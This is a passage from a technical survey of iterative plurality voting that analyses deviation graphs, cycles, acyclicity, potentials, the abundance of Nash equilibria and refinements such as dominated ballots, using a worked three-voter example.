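| **Voter 2: a** | a, sink | a → (a,b,b) | a → (a,c,c) |
| **Voter 2: b** | a → (a,b,b) | b, sink | a → (a,b,b), (a,c,c) |
| **Voter 2: c** | a → (a,c,c) | a → (a,b,b), (a,c,c) | c, sink |

**Voter 1 votes b**

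| | Voter 3: a | Voter 3: b | Voter 3: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 2: a** | a → (b,b,a), (b,a,b) | b → (a,a,b), (c,a,b) | a → (b,b,c), (b,c,c), (b,a,b) |
| **Voter 2: b** | b → (a,b,a), (c,b,a) | b, sink | b → (a,b,c), (c,b,c) |
| **Voter 2: c** | a → (b,b,a), (b,c,b), (b,c,c) | b → (a,c,b), (c,c,b), (b,c,c) | c → (b,b,c) |

**Voter 1 votes c**

| | Voter 3: a | Voter 3: b | Voter 3: c |
|---|---|---|---|
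| **Voter 2: a** | a → (c,c,a), (c,a,c) | a → (c,b,b), (c,c,b), (c,a,c) | c → (a,a,c), (b,a,c) |
| **Voter 2: b** | a → (c,c,a), (c,b,b), (c,b,c) | b → (c,b,c) | c → (a,b,c) |
| **Voter 2: c** | c → (a,c,a), (b,c,a) | c → (a,c,b), (c,b,b) | c, sink |

The five sinks are (*a*, *a*, *a*), (*b*, *b*, *b*), (*c*, *c*, *c*), (*a*, *b*, *b*) and (*a*, *c*, *c*), so every alternative wins in some equilibrium. If the voters submit full rankings, each sink corresponds to eight ranking profiles, so 40 of the 216 ranking profiles are equilibria.

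The three unanimous sinks have no arrows in or out. When all three voters name the same alternative, changing any one ballot leaves the winner the same, so no profitable deviation starts or ends there. Voters who move only by profitable deviations will never reach a unanimous profile unless they start at one. Each of the other two sinks has four incoming arrows.

In the first table, voter 1 votes for her favourite, which the tie-break also favours, and she never gains by switching. Every arrow in that table goes to (*a*, *b*, *b*) or (*a*, *c*, *c*). Exactly two arrows leave the truthful profile, (*a*, *b*, *c*): voter 3's switch to *b* and voter 2's switch to *c*. The voter who switches gets her second choice and the other gets her favourite, so each would rather the other switched. Either switch produces an equilibrium, so the order of moves decides whether *b* or *c* wins.

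Every profile is at most three deviations from an equilibrium. Besides the five sinks, six profiles are one deviation away from a sink, eight are two away and eight are three away. These are the lengths of the shortest paths, which the voters need not take.

### Two cycles

Some sequences of deviations form cycles. For example, the following four moves start and end at (*b*, *a*, *b*), where *b* wins.

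| Profile | Winner | Next move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b,a,b) | b | voter 1 switches to c | three-way tie, a wins |
| (c,a,b) | a | voter 3 switches to c | c wins |
| (c,a,c) | c | voter 1 switches to b | three-way tie, a wins |
| (b,a,c) | a | voter 3 switches to b | b wins |

Exchanging voters 2 and 3 in this cycle gives the only other cycle in the graph: (*b*, *b*, *a*), (*c*, *b*, *a*), (*c*, *c*, *a*), (*b*, *c*, *a*).

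Voter 1 wants *a* to win, but in both of her moves she votes for a candidate she likes less, which splits the votes three ways and lets *a* win on the tie-break. She could have voted for *a* instead. A direct reply is a profitable deviation in which the voter votes for the alternative that then wins, so neither of her moves is a direct reply. Meir and colleagues use the same cycle in a smaller election, with two voters and one fixed vote for *a*, to show that best responses alone do not prevent cycling. Voter 1's switch to *c* at (*b*, *a*, *b*) is a best response because it elects her favourite. Deleting every arrow that is not a best response would leave 36 of the 42, and both cycles would survive.

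Each cycle also depends on the third voter not changing her vote. In the first, voter 2 keeps voting for *a*, which she ranks last, although she could elect either *b* or *c* whenever the three votes differ. At the other two profiles, voter 1 can also leave the cycle by voting for *a* directly. Every profile in the two cycles therefore has an arrow leading out, and once the voters leave a cycle they cannot return to it or enter the other.

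### A game with no sink

Suppose voter 2 could vote only for *a*, and voters 1 and 3 only for *b* or *c*. Then *a* would win exactly when voters 1 and 3 voted differently. Voter 1 wants *a* to win and voter 3 wants anything else, so one of them would always want to change their vote, and there would be no equilibrium.

The simplest version has two voters and two alternatives. Voter 1 prefers *a* to *b* and voter 2 prefers *b* to *a*. Each votes for *a* or *b*, and the rule elects *a* if the votes agree and *b* if they differ.

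| | Voter 2: a | Voter 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1: a** | a | b |
| **Voter 1: b** | b | a |

At (*a*, *a*) the winner is *a*, so voter 2 switches to *b*, and *b* wins at (*a*, *b*). Voter 1 then switches to *b*, and *a* wins at (*b*, *b*). Voter 2 moves to (*b*, *a*), and voter 1 moves back to (*a*, *a*). All four profiles lie on this cycle, and each has exactly one arrow out, so the graph has no sink. Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, has the same graph.

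The two-voter rule is perverse, since two votes for *b* elect *a*. Under ordinary plurality with at least three equally weighted voters, a unanimous profile is always an equilibrium, for the reason given above. But Meir and colleagues note that a less artificial rule, plurality with weighted voters and random tie-breaking, can also have no pure equilibrium.

A set of profiles is a sink equilibrium if no arrow leads out of it and each member can be reached from every other by following arrows. Every finite game has at least one, even if its graph has no sink. A pure equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one member. In the two-voter game, all four profiles form a single sink equilibrium. The two cycles in the three-voter example are not sink equilibria, because deviations lead out of them.

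Rankings do not always determine whether play stays in such a region. In *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) studied players who keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned and gradually shift towards the best performers. They proved that the pure profiles in any region to which such learning reliably returns must be closed under profitable deviations, counting moves between equally good outcomes as deviations too. The converse fails in a game they built with three players who have two strategies each, where play that starts arbitrarily close to a set closed in this sense drifts away because of the sizes of the payoffs.

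Under this model, a single profile attracts these learners only if every player would strictly lose by changing her strategy, and voting games tend not to have such profiles. None of the five equilibria in the three-voter example is one, because in each of them voter 1, at least, could cast any ballot without changing the winner.

### Acyclic, order-free acyclic and weakly acyclic games

Cycles can be more or less serious, and three properties separate the cases.

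- A game is acyclic if its deviation graph has no cycles. Every sequence of profitable deviations then ends, whoever moves and whichever profitable deviation she picks, and it can end only at an equilibrium. The literature also calls this the finite improvement property.
- A game is order-free acyclic if some restriction on the voters' choice of ballots guarantees that deviations end, in whatever order the voters move. The restriction must leave at least one move to every voter who has a profitable deviation.
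- A game is weakly acyclic if from every profile at least one path of profitable deviations leads to an equilibrium.

Every acyclic game is order-free acyclic, because it needs no restriction on moves. Every order-free acyclic game is weakly acyclic, because the restricted moves form a path to an equilibrium, and every weakly acyclic game has a pure equilibrium. Meir's *Strong and Weak Acyclicity in Iterative Voting* presents these implications and their variants for best responses and direct replies. None of the converses holds in general.

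The three-voter example is order-free acyclic but not acyclic. The restriction that works is to allow only direct replies. This removes four arrows, all of them voter 1's, and each cycle loses two. The 38 arrows that remain contain no cycle, and the longest path through them has six steps, for example

$$(b,c,a) \to (b,c,b) \to (b,c,c) \to (b,b,c) \to (c,b,c) \to (a,b,c) \to (a,b,b).$$

Meir and colleagues proved that direct replies end in every unweighted plurality election with a fixed tie-breaking order.

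A weakly acyclic game need not be order-free acyclic. Nikolai Kukushkin, a game theorist who studied acyclicity for game forms in general, knew of no game form that guaranteed the weaker property for all rankings without also guaranteeing the stronger. Meir and colleagues found one. It is a plurality election with alphabetical tie-breaking and four alternatives, which start with 0, 1, 2 and 3 votes for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Voters 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 3. Voter 1 may vote only for *c* or *d*, voter 2 only for *b* or *c*, and voter 3 only for *a*, *b* or *d*. Let their rankings be *cdba*, *bcad* and *abcd*. Then this cycle is possible:

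| Profile | Totals for a, b, c, d | Winner | Voter who moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c,b,a) | 3, 3, 3, 3 | a | 1, to d |
| (d,b,a) | 3, 3, 2, 4 | d | 2, to c |
| (d,c,a) | 3, 1, 4, 4 | c | 3, to b |
| (d,c,b) | 0, 4, 4, 4 | b | 1, to c |
| (c,c,b) | 0, 4, 5, 3 | c | 2, to b |
| (c,b,b) | 0, 6, 3, 3 | b | 3, to a |

At each step the voter who moves has only one profitable deviation, so no restriction on ballots can break the cycle. If the voters take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, the cycle repeats forever. It ends if voter 3 moves before voter 2 at (*d*, *b*, *a*) and votes for *b*, which gives the equilibrium (*d*, *b*, *b*). Meir and colleagues showed that, whatever the three rankings are, some order of moves leads out of such a cycle to an equilibrium.

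A game can have an equilibrium without being weakly acyclic. Add to the two-voter game without a sink a third alternative, *c*, that both voters like best, so that their rankings are *cab* and *cba*. If both vote for *c*, it wins. If only voter 1 votes for it, *b* wins, and if only voter 2 does, *a* wins. The other four profiles have the same winners as before. The profile in which both vote for *c* is an equilibrium, since each voter gets her favourite. But neither can gain by being the first to switch to *c*, so voters who start at one of the original four profiles cycle among them forever.

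Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011) proved in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* that a game is weakly acyclic if every subgame, formed by removing some of the players' strategies, has exactly one pure equilibrium. They also showed that having at least one in every subgame is not enough in general. The uniqueness condition is not necessary. The three-voter example is weakly acyclic, although it has five equilibria and its subgame in which voter 2 can only play *a* has none.

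### Functions that rise along every arrow

To prove that a game is acyclic, it is enough to find a function $P$ that assigns each profile a number and increases with every profitable deviation. Such a function is called a potential. If a sequence of profitable deviations returned to its starting profile, the value of $P$ at that profile would have to be greater than itself.

The converse is also true, so a finite game is acyclic exactly when it has a potential. Milchtaich, who credits the result to earlier work by Monderer, Shapley and Kukushkin, gives a short proof. In an acyclic game no path visits a profile twice, so the longest path out of each profile has a finite length. Let

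$$P(s) = -(\text{length of the longest path that starts at } s).$$

If there is an arrow from $s$ to $t$, then putting that arrow in front of the longest path from $t$ gives a path from $s$ that is one step longer. So $P(s)$ is at least $P(t) + 1$, and $P$ falls along the arrow. The equilibria are the profiles where $P$ is zero.

The same construction works when moves are restricted. In the three-voter example with direct replies only, $P$ runs from −6 at (*b*, *c*, *a*) to 0 at the sinks. Weakly acyclic games have a weak potential, which need only rise along at least one arrow out of every profile that is not an equilibrium. Minus the distance to the nearest sink is one such function. With all 42 arrows restored, it takes the values −2, −3, −2 and −3 around the first cycle in the example. It falls on voter 1's detours, but every profile on the cycle has some arrow along which it rises.

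A potential may also rise when a voter makes an unprofitable move, but an exact ordinal potential rises when one voter changes her ballot if and only if she prefers the new winner. It must therefore stay level when the winner stays the same. Kukushkin (2011), in *Acyclicity of improvements in finite game forms*, proved that a game form guarantees an exact ordinal potential, whatever the voters' rankings, only if it is a dictatorship, in the sense that at most one voter can affect the winner. Conversely, every dictatorship guarantees one, because the dictator's own ranking of the winners serves as the potential.

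A walk through the three-voter example shows how the demand fails when several voters matter.

1. Start at (*a*, *a*, *a*), and let voter 2 switch to *b*. The winner is still *a*, so $P$ stays level.
2. Voter 3 switches to *b*, which now wins. She prefers *b* to *a*, so $P$ rises.
3. Voter 1 switches to *b*, and then voter 2 switches back to *a*. The winner is *b* throughout, so $P$ stays level.
4. Voter 1 switches back to *a*, which wins with two votes. She prefers it, so $P$ rises again.
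5. Voter 3 switches back to *a*. The winner does not change, and the voters are at (*a*, *a*, *a*) once more.

$P$ has increased twice and never decreased, yet it has returned to its starting value, a contradiction. The walk never uses *c*, so the same contradiction arises for majority voting between two candidates. That game is nevertheless acyclic, because a voter can gain only by switching to the candidate she prefers. Each voter therefore moves at most once, and the number of sincere votes is a potential. Kukushkin's theorem thus does not rule out voting rules under which every sequence of profitable deviations ends.

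Few common voting rules always give acyclic games, and Meir and colleagues remark that cycles are easy to find for most common rules. One rule that always gives acyclic games puts the alternatives in a fixed order and elects the first one that at least one voter names. Kukushkin conjectured that in all such rules, as in this one, each ballot stands for a single alternative and the winner is always an alternative that some voter's ballot stands for.

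Meir and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a rule for twenty or more voters. Each of the *n* voters chooses between two ballots. The rule uses 2*n* of the $2^n$ profiles, any two of which differ in at least three ballots. Each of these elects its own alternative, and all the others elect *z*. To show that such profiles exist, Meir and colleagues chose them at random. For twenty voters, the probability that some two of the forty differ in fewer than three ballots is at most $4n^4/2^n$, about 0.61, so some choice works.

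No cycle is possible under this rule. An arrow always changes the winner, so a cycle could not contain two ordinary profiles in a row and would have to alternate between special and ordinary profiles. But the special profiles on either side of an ordinary one would differ in at most two ballots, so they would have to be the same profile. The voter who gained by leaving it would then have to gain again by going back, which is impossible. The rule also breaks the conjectured pattern, because twenty voters with two ballots each can represent at most forty alternatives, and here forty-one can win.

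### The size of the graph

The deviation graph grows quickly with the number of voters and alternatives. With *m* alternatives and *n* voters, a plurality election has $m^n$ profiles, and an election with full rankings, such as Borda, has $(m!)^n$. Ten voters and five alternatives give 9,765,625 profiles under plurality and about 6 × 10²⁰ under Borda.

A computer can check all these properties if the graph is small enough to write down. Das and colleagues express them as formulas in a logic that can define a set by repeatedly adding nodes until nothing more qualifies. The test for weak acyclicity starts with the sinks and repeatedly adds every profile that has an arrow into the set. The game is weakly acyclic if the final set contains every profile. In the three-voter example, the set grows from 5 profiles to 11, then 19, then all 27.

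The test for acyclicity starts instead with the profiles that no arrow enters, and adds a profile once every profile with an arrow into it is already in the set. In the example, the test stops at once with five profiles in the set: the three unanimous ones, (*b*, *a*, *a*) and (*c*, *a*, *a*). The other 22 are never added because each lies on a cycle or can be reached from one.

Both checks take at most quadratic time in the number of profiles. Das and colleagues point out that this is efficient only relative to the size of the graph, which can be exponentially larger than the description of the game.

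## Why equilibria are many and elect different winners

Between them, the five sinks of the three-voter example elect all three alternatives, and they are stable for two different reasons. In (*a*, *a*, *a*), (*b*, *b*, *b*) and (*c*, *c*, *c*), no voter is pivotal, meaning that none can change the winner by changing only her own ballot, so these profiles are equilibria whatever the voters prefer. In (*a*, *b*, *b*) and (*a*, *c*, *c*), voters 2 and 3 are both pivotal, but the only other winner either can obtain is *a*, which both rank last.

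### A lead of three votes

Suppose an alternative *w* wins a plurality election by at least three votes. If a voter switches from *w* to another alternative *x*, *w*'s lead over *x* shrinks by two, so *w* is still at least one vote ahead. If a voter switches to *x* from a third alternative, the lead shrinks by only one. No single voter can change the winner, so nobody has a profitable deviation, and the profile is an equilibrium whatever the voters' rankings.

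When *w* leads by exactly two votes, a voter who leaves *w* can produce a tie by switching to an alternative that was two votes behind. If the tie-breaking order puts *w* first, *w* still wins. Otherwise the switch changes the winner, and the profile is an equilibrium only if everyone who voted for *w* prefers it to that alternative. For example, with four voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, three votes for *a* and one for *b* is an equilibrium for all rankings, but three votes for *b* and one for *a* is an equilibrium only if the three who voted for *b* all prefer it to *a*. When the lead is one vote or there is a tie, people who voted for losing alternatives can also change the winner, so their rankings matter too.

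With three or more voters, an alternative that everyone votes for leads by at least three votes, so no single voter can change the outcome. Every alternative therefore wins in some equilibrium, whatever the voters' rankings, even one that every voter ranks last. Osborne (2024), in *Models in Political Economy*, concludes that the Nash equilibria are "unrelated to the individuals' preferences". The result does not hold with two voters. If both vote for *c* and one of them prefers *a*, she can switch to *a*, which then wins the alphabetical tie-break.

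Other rules have similar thresholds. Under veto, a voter who switches their veto from *x* to the winner *w* shrinks the gap by two, so a lead of three is again enough. *Best Reply Dynamics for Scoring Rules*, by Reyhani and Wilson, works out which alternatives can win under veto after one more move, and all of them are within two points of the current winner. But a unanimous veto lowers the score of only one alternative, so with three alternatives a lead of three takes six voters, three vetoing each of the winner's rivals. Under Borda with three alternatives, one voter can shift the gap by up to four points, so a lead of five is safe, and five voters who all submit the same ranking produce one.

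The lead argument also gives a lower bound on the number of equilibria for an election of any size. Ten voters choosing among five alternatives under plurality can produce 9,765,625 ballot profiles. The table counts those in which one particular alternative wins by three or more votes.

| Votes for the winner | Ways to choose who casts them | Ways the others can vote without coming within two | Profiles |
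|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 8 | 45 | 16 | 720 |
| 7 | 120 | 64 | 7,680 |
| 6 | 210 | 252 | 52,920 |
| 5 | 252 | 600 | 151,200 |

Four votes do not give a winner a large enough lead, because the other six votes cannot be split among four rivals with at most one each. There are 212,561 profiles with a large enough lead for each possible winner, or 1,062,805 for all five. About 11% of all profiles are therefore equilibria whatever the voters' rankings.

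### Why near-ties become rare

In large electorates the share is far higher. If each voter chooses between two alternatives by tossing a coin, all ballot profiles are equally likely, so the share of profiles with a lead of three or more equals the probability of such a lead. Each vote moves the gap between the alternatives up or down by one, and after *n* votes the gap is typically around √*n*. Because the gap is spread over roughly √*n* values, the probability that it lies within two of zero falls in proportion to 1/√*n*.

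| Voters | Probability of a lead of two or less |
|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24% |

With 10,000 voters, at least 97.6% of all ballot profiles are equilibria for every possible set of rankings. Adding a third alternative makes near-ties for first place about 1.5 times as likely, but their probability falls at the same rate as the number of voters grows. In *Trembling toward Duverger*, Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) find the same rate for near-ties between second and third place when voters with random preferences vote truthfully.

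Real voters don't choose at random, and if they lean independently towards one alternative, near-ties are even rarer than if they tossed coins. But near-ties are common in a committee of five, so which profiles are equilibria depends on the voters' rankings.

By the same reasoning, truthful voting is an equilibrium if its plurality winner leads by three or more votes. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that plurality with three or more alternatives is open to manipulation for some rankings, but for all of those rankings the truthful vote is tied or within two votes of a tie.

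### Random games with ties

Voting games have so many equilibria because voters are so often indifferent between two neighbouring profiles, and indifference has the same effect in games that have nothing to do with voting. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019), in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, studied games in which each of *N* players has two strategies and every payoff is an independent random draw from the same distribution. Let α be the probability that two draws are equal. From a given profile, a player gains by switching with probability (1 − α)/2, so the profile is an equilibrium with probability ((1 + α)/2)$^N$. There are 2$^N$ profiles, and the expected number of equilibria is

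$$2^N \left(\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\right)^N = (1+\alpha)^N.$$

Without ties, the expected number of pure equilibria is 1 regardless of the number of players, and a large game has none with probability about 37%. If half of all comparisons are ties, a game with 15 players has about 438 pure equilibria on average. Amiet and colleagues proved that whenever ties have positive probability, the actual number stays close to its expected value in large games. Strict equilibria, in which every player would lose by switching, disappear in such games.

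Majority voting between two alternatives also gives each player two strategies, so the formula's prediction can be compared directly with the true number of equilibria. With 15 voters, a voter is pivotal only if the other 14 split evenly, which happens in 3,432 of their 16,384 combinations of ballots. That makes α about 0.79, and the formula predicts roughly 6,200 equilibria among the 32,768 profiles. The true number is about three times as large. All 19,898 profiles with a lead of three or more votes are equilibria. The other 12,870 have a lead of one vote and are equilibria only if all eight voters on the winning side prefer the winner. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either alternative, these profiles add about 50 equilibria on average.

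The formula falls short because it treats the players' payoffs as independent. In an election, payoff ties occur together, since a lead of three votes leaves every voter indifferent between her ballots. The probability of a payoff tie also rises towards 1 as the electorate grows, instead of staying constant. The random-game result therefore explains why indifference produces many equilibria, but it poorly predicts how many an election has.

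It also explains why voters can't reach some equilibria by profitable deviations. A profile has no arrows in or out if every player is indifferent between it and the profile she would reach by switching her action. In a random game this has probability α$^N$, so the expected number of such profiles is (2α)$^N$, which grows with *N* if α is above a half. Amiet and colleagues found that in large games every equilibrium is reachable if α is below a half, and that some are unreachable otherwise. The unanimous profiles of the three-voter example are isolated in this way.

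### Pivotal voters who must coordinate

The equilibria (*a*, *b*, *b*) and (*a*, *c*, *c*) have a winning margin of one vote, so the lead argument does not apply to them. They exist because voters 2 and 3 both want to defeat *a* but disagree about which alternative should win instead. Starting from the truthful profile, whichever of them switches first votes for her second choice and makes it the winner.

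Each of them therefore has a reason to wait for the other, but *a* wins as long as both wait. If the voters cast their ballots once and simultaneously, something other than the order of moves has to settle the matter, such as a poll, an agreement or a habit of voting for one of the two.

Osborne describes a larger election with the same conflict. Sixty per cent of the voters prefer both *a* and *b* to *c* but are split about equally over which of the two is better. The other forty per cent like *c* best. With 100 voters and sincere ballots, the totals are 30, 30 and 40, and *c* wins although 60 voters rank it last. This is an equilibrium, and so are the profiles where all 60 vote for *a* or all 60 vote for *b*.

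In the three-voter example, voter 2 or voter 3 can dislodge *a* alone, but no voter in the larger election is pivotal. Ten supporters of *b* would have to switch together before *a* could tie with *c* and win the alphabetical tie-break. The majority still has to coordinate, but its members have no individual incentive to begin, since the first to switch would change nothing. The bad outcome persists because *c*'s lead is large.

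Osborne then uses a model in which voters are uncertain about each other's preferences to ask whether one of these outcomes is more likely than the others. Under some conditions, the majority unites behind *a* or *b* in every equilibrium once the electorate is large enough, but under others, *c* still wins in some equilibria however large the electorate becomes.

### Bad equilibria of strategy-proof rules

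A voting rule can have bad equilibria even when honest voting is a dominant strategy. Majority rule between two alternatives is strategy-proof, but suppose three voters all prefer *b* and all vote for *a*. Then *a* wins by three votes to none, and no single voter can change the result, so the profile is an equilibrium. This can happen because a dominant strategy need not be a voter's only best response. When the other two vote for *a*, *a* wins whichever way the third votes, so voting for *a* is also a best response.

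This election has eight profiles. The four in which *b* wins are all equilibria, and so is (*a*, *a*, *a*). In the remaining three, *a* wins by two votes to one, and either of the two who voted for *a* would gain by switching.

*Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) makes the same point about the median rule for alternatives on a line. In the three-voter example, this rule had an equilibrium that elected the Condorcet loser because everyone named *a*. With three or more voters, everyone naming *a* is an equilibrium even when they all like *b* best. The argument also covers the rule that elects the lowest position anyone names, where two voters are enough because neither can raise the minimum alone. Yamamura notes that the problem extends to the generalised median rules, which take the median of the voters' choices together with some fixed positions. All of them have equilibria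 with inefficient winners, meaning that another alternative would be better for some voters and worse for none.

These equilibria share a structure that follows from a step in Saijo and colleagues' proofs. Let $s$ be an equilibrium of a strategy-proof rule, and let $h_i$ be voter *i*'s honest ballot.

1. Because $s$ is an equilibrium, she does not prefer $f(h_i, s_{-i})$ to $f(s)$.
2. Because honesty is a dominant strategy, she does not prefer $f(s)$ to $f(h_i, s_{-i})$.
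3. Her ranking has no ties, so the two winners are the same.

From any equilibrium, then, any one voter can return to her honest ballot without changing the winner. If the equilibrium elects the wrong alternative, that is the combined effect of two or more insincere ballots. In the three-voter example under the median rule, with the line *a*, *c*, *b*, suppose all three voters name *a*. If only voter 2 changes to her true favourite, *b*, or only voter 3 changes to *c*, then *a* still wins. If both change, the median moves to *c*, the Condorcet winner.

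People do end up in such equilibria. Bochet (2023) describes a 2006 experiment in which Cason and colleagues compared two strategy-proof rules, only one of which had bad Nash equilibria. Under that rule, participants chose their dominant strategies barely half the time and got stuck at the bad outcomes. Under the other rule, they chose dominant strategies significantly more often.

A theoretical reply is that such equilibria depend on voters being as willing to cast a dishonest ballot as an honest one when both give the same result. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) adds a requirement based on the idea that people are more likely to choose actions that give them higher payoffs. The bad equilibria fail this requirement under strategy-proof rules where nobody can change the outcome without changing her own payoff. Single-winner voting with strict rankings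 always meets this condition on payoffs, since a voter who changes the winner gets one she likes more or less than before.

### What equilibrium still excludes

In *Convergence of Iterative Scoring Rules*, Lev and Rosenschein (2016) call standard Nash equilibria "virtually useless as an analytic tool" because an alternative that everyone ranks last can win. Reyhani and Wilson likewise find far too many equilibria for the concept to give a credible prediction. The criticism is justified when the concept is used to predict the winner of a plurality election. With three or more voters, every alternative wins in some equilibrium, whatever the rankings, so knowing the rankings does not narrow the set of equilibrium winners.

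Nash equilibrium is much better at ruling out ballot profiles than winners, at least when elections are close. In the three-voter example, it rules out 22 of the 27 profiles, including the truthful one. The Condorcet loser, *a*, wins in 13 profiles, but the only equilibrium among them is the one in which all three voters vote for *a*.

With two alternatives, an odd number of voters and no abstentions, the alternative that a majority prefers can lose in equilibrium only by three votes or more. If the winner leads by one vote, everyone who voted for it is pivotal, so in equilibrium they must all prefer it. These voters are more than half of the electorate, so the winner is the alternative that a majority prefers.

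Part of this carries over to plurality with more alternatives. Suppose *w* leads *x* by one vote and the tie-breaking order favours *x*. Anyone who did not vote for *x* could elect it by switching to it, either outright or through the tie-break, so in an equilibrium all of these voters must prefer *w* to *x*. They outnumber the voters who chose *x*, so *w* beats *x* in a pairwise majority comparison. In (*a*, *b*, *b*), for example, *b* leads *a* by one vote, the alphabetical order favours *a*, and two of the three voters prefer *b* to *a*. The argument does not apply to alternatives further behind *w*. In this profile, *b* wins although a majority prefers *c* to *b*, because *c* has no votes.

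A close result in equilibrium is therefore evidence of what voters want, but a lead of three or more votes can occur in equilibrium whatever the voters' rankings are.

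## Stricter definitions of equilibrium

Most of the unwanted equilibria exist because a voter who cannot change the winner has no reason to prefer one ballot to another. A refinement is a stricter definition of equilibrium. Most of the refinements below give such a voter a reason to prefer one ballot, and one lets voters change their ballots together. The table lists the equilibria each refinement leaves in the three-voter example, where voters 1, 2 and 3 have the rankings *acb*, *bca* and *cba*.

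| Added requirement | Profiles that remain | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | (a,a,a), (b,b,b), (c,c,c), (a,b,b), (a,c,c) | a, b or c |
| Nobody casts a dominated ballot | (a,b,b), (a,c,c) | b or c |
| A voter who cannot change the winner votes truthfully | (a,b,b), (a,c,c) | b or c |
| A voter who cannot change the winner abstains | voter 1 votes a, the others abstain | a |
| No group can gain by changing ballots together | (a,c,c), (c,c,c) | c |
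| Ballots stay best if others' votes might be misread | (a,b,b), (a,c,c) | b or c |

The row for abstention contains a new profile because abstaining adds a ballot to the game.

### Dominated ballots

For a given voter, one ballot weakly dominates another if it never elects a winner she likes less, however the other voters vote, and sometimes elects one she likes more. One refinement of Nash equilibrium keeps only the equilibria in which no voter casts a weakly dominated ballot.

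In the example, voting for *a* dominates both of voter 1's other ballots, because *a* is her favourite and wins ties. Voters 2 and 3 rank *a* last, and for each of them a vote for *b* dominates a vote for *a*. Neither *b* nor *c* dominates the other, because each is the better ballot against some votes. Four profiles of undominated ballots remain, and only (*a*, *b*, *b*) and (*a*, *c*, *c*) are equilibria. All three unanimous profiles are excluded, because voters 2 and 3 vote for their worst alternative in (*a*, *a*, *a*) and voter 1 does not vote for *a* in the other two.

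Requiring voters to cast undominated ballots removes every bad equilibrium of a strategy-proof rule. Under such a rule, an honest ballot never gives a voter a worse result than another ballot would, so it dominates any ballot that sometimes leads to a different winner. Every undominated ballot therefore leads to the same winner as the honest one, whatever the other voters do.

Ruling out dominated ballots achieves much less under plurality. In *When are Plurality Rule Voting Games Dominance-Solvable?*, Dhillon and Lockwood (1999) assume that a random draw breaks ties, and show that with more than three voters the only dominated ballot is a vote for one's worst alternative. Building on work by Francesco De Sinopoli, they also show that every alternative except a strict Condorcet loser, which loses every pairwise comparison outright, wins with probability at least one half in some undominated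 equilibrium. With more than three voters, the refinement therefore always leaves some equilibrium, but it can remove at most one alternative from the possible winners.

One of their examples has six voters, two each with the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. If the *abc* and *cab* voters choose *a* and the *bca* voters choose *b*, then *a* wins by four votes to two. No supporter of *a* wants to cause a tie with *b*, and nobody has voted for her last choice. In the same way, *b* can win with the votes of the *abc* and *bca* voters, and *c* with those of the *bca* and *cab* voters.

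An electorate of three is a special case. With three alternatives and random tie-breaking, a vote for a voter's second choice is also dominated if she prefers a three-way draw to a certain win for that choice. This depends on the strength of her preferences, which her ranking does not show. Voting for her favourite then dominates both other ballots.

### Eliminating ballots repeatedly

If everyone knows that nobody will cast a dominated ballot, each voter can ignore those ballots when she compares her own, and more ballots may then become dominated. Farquharson's sophisticated voting repeats this elimination until no dominated ballots remain. Dhillon and Lockwood call a game dominance-solvable if all the surviving profiles give the same outcome. The order of elimination does not affect this as long as no voter is indifferent between two different outcomes.

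In the three-voter example the process stops after one round. Voters 2 and 3 each still have *b* and *c*, and which is better depends on what the other does.

It goes further if we change two of the rankings so that the three voters have *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and keep the alphabetical tie-break.

1. In the first round, voter 1 keeps only *a*, as before, and voter 2 keeps *b* and *c*. Voter 3 keeps only *c*. When voters 1 and 2 choose *a* and *b*, her vote for *c* produces a three-way tie that elects *a*, now her second choice, so she has no need to support anyone else.
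2. In the second round, voter 2 can count on votes for *a* and *c*. If she votes *b*, the tie elects *a*, her worst alternative. If she votes *c*, it wins.

The only surviving profile, (*a*, *c*, *c*), elects voter 1's last choice, even though her favourite wins every tie. The tie-break hurts her because voter 3 has less to fear from a tie and no longer has to help *b* to avoid something worse. Voter 2 then has to vote for *c*. In the original example voter 3 ranked *a* last, so a tie threatened voters 2 and 3 equally.

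The same thing happens if a person holds the advantage. In an exercise in Giacomo Bonanno's *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), Ann and two other club members elect a president, and if all three votes differ, the candidate Ann voted for wins. If Ann ranks the candidates *abc* and the other two rank them *bca* and *cab*, *c* again wins after two rounds of elimination.

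For larger electorates, Dhillon and Lockwood found that whether the game is dominance-solvable depends on how many voters agree about the worst alternative. Suppose that seven of ten voters rank *c* last. After the first round of elimination, *c* can get at most three votes, and the other seven go to *a* or *b*, one of which must get at least four. Votes for *c* are then wasted, so its supporters turn to *a* or *b*, and the majority's preference between those two decides the election. With three alternatives, the game is always dominance-solvable if more than two thirds of the voters agree on the worst. It is never dominance-solvable if the share is somewhat below two thirds, and only a narrow range between remains unsettled.

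With more alternatives, the same argument eliminates them one at a time. At each step with *k* alternatives left, more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters must agree on the worst. Suppose five voters have the rankings *acbd*, *bacd*, *abcd*, *bacd* and *dabc*. Four of the five rank *d* last, and once *d* is eliminated, four of the five rank *c* last. Three of the five prefer *a* to *b*, so *a* wins.

 

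The conditions for a solution are hard to meet. Dhillon and Lockwood calculate that if every ranking is equally likely for every voter, the two-thirds condition holds in 33% of elections with four voters, 6% with ten and 0.3% with twenty. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because real voters' opinions tend to be correlated. When the condition holds, the winner is a Condorcet winner. With only three voters, the process can elect an alternative even when no Condorcet winner exists. For example, it elects *c* when the rankings are *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. *Scoring rule voting games and dominance solvability* (Buenrostro, Dhillon and Vida, 2013) extends the analysis to approval voting, Borda and other scoring rules with three alternatives. Under these rules, enough agreement about either the best or the worst alternative is also sufficient for a solution.

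### Voting truthfully when it makes no difference

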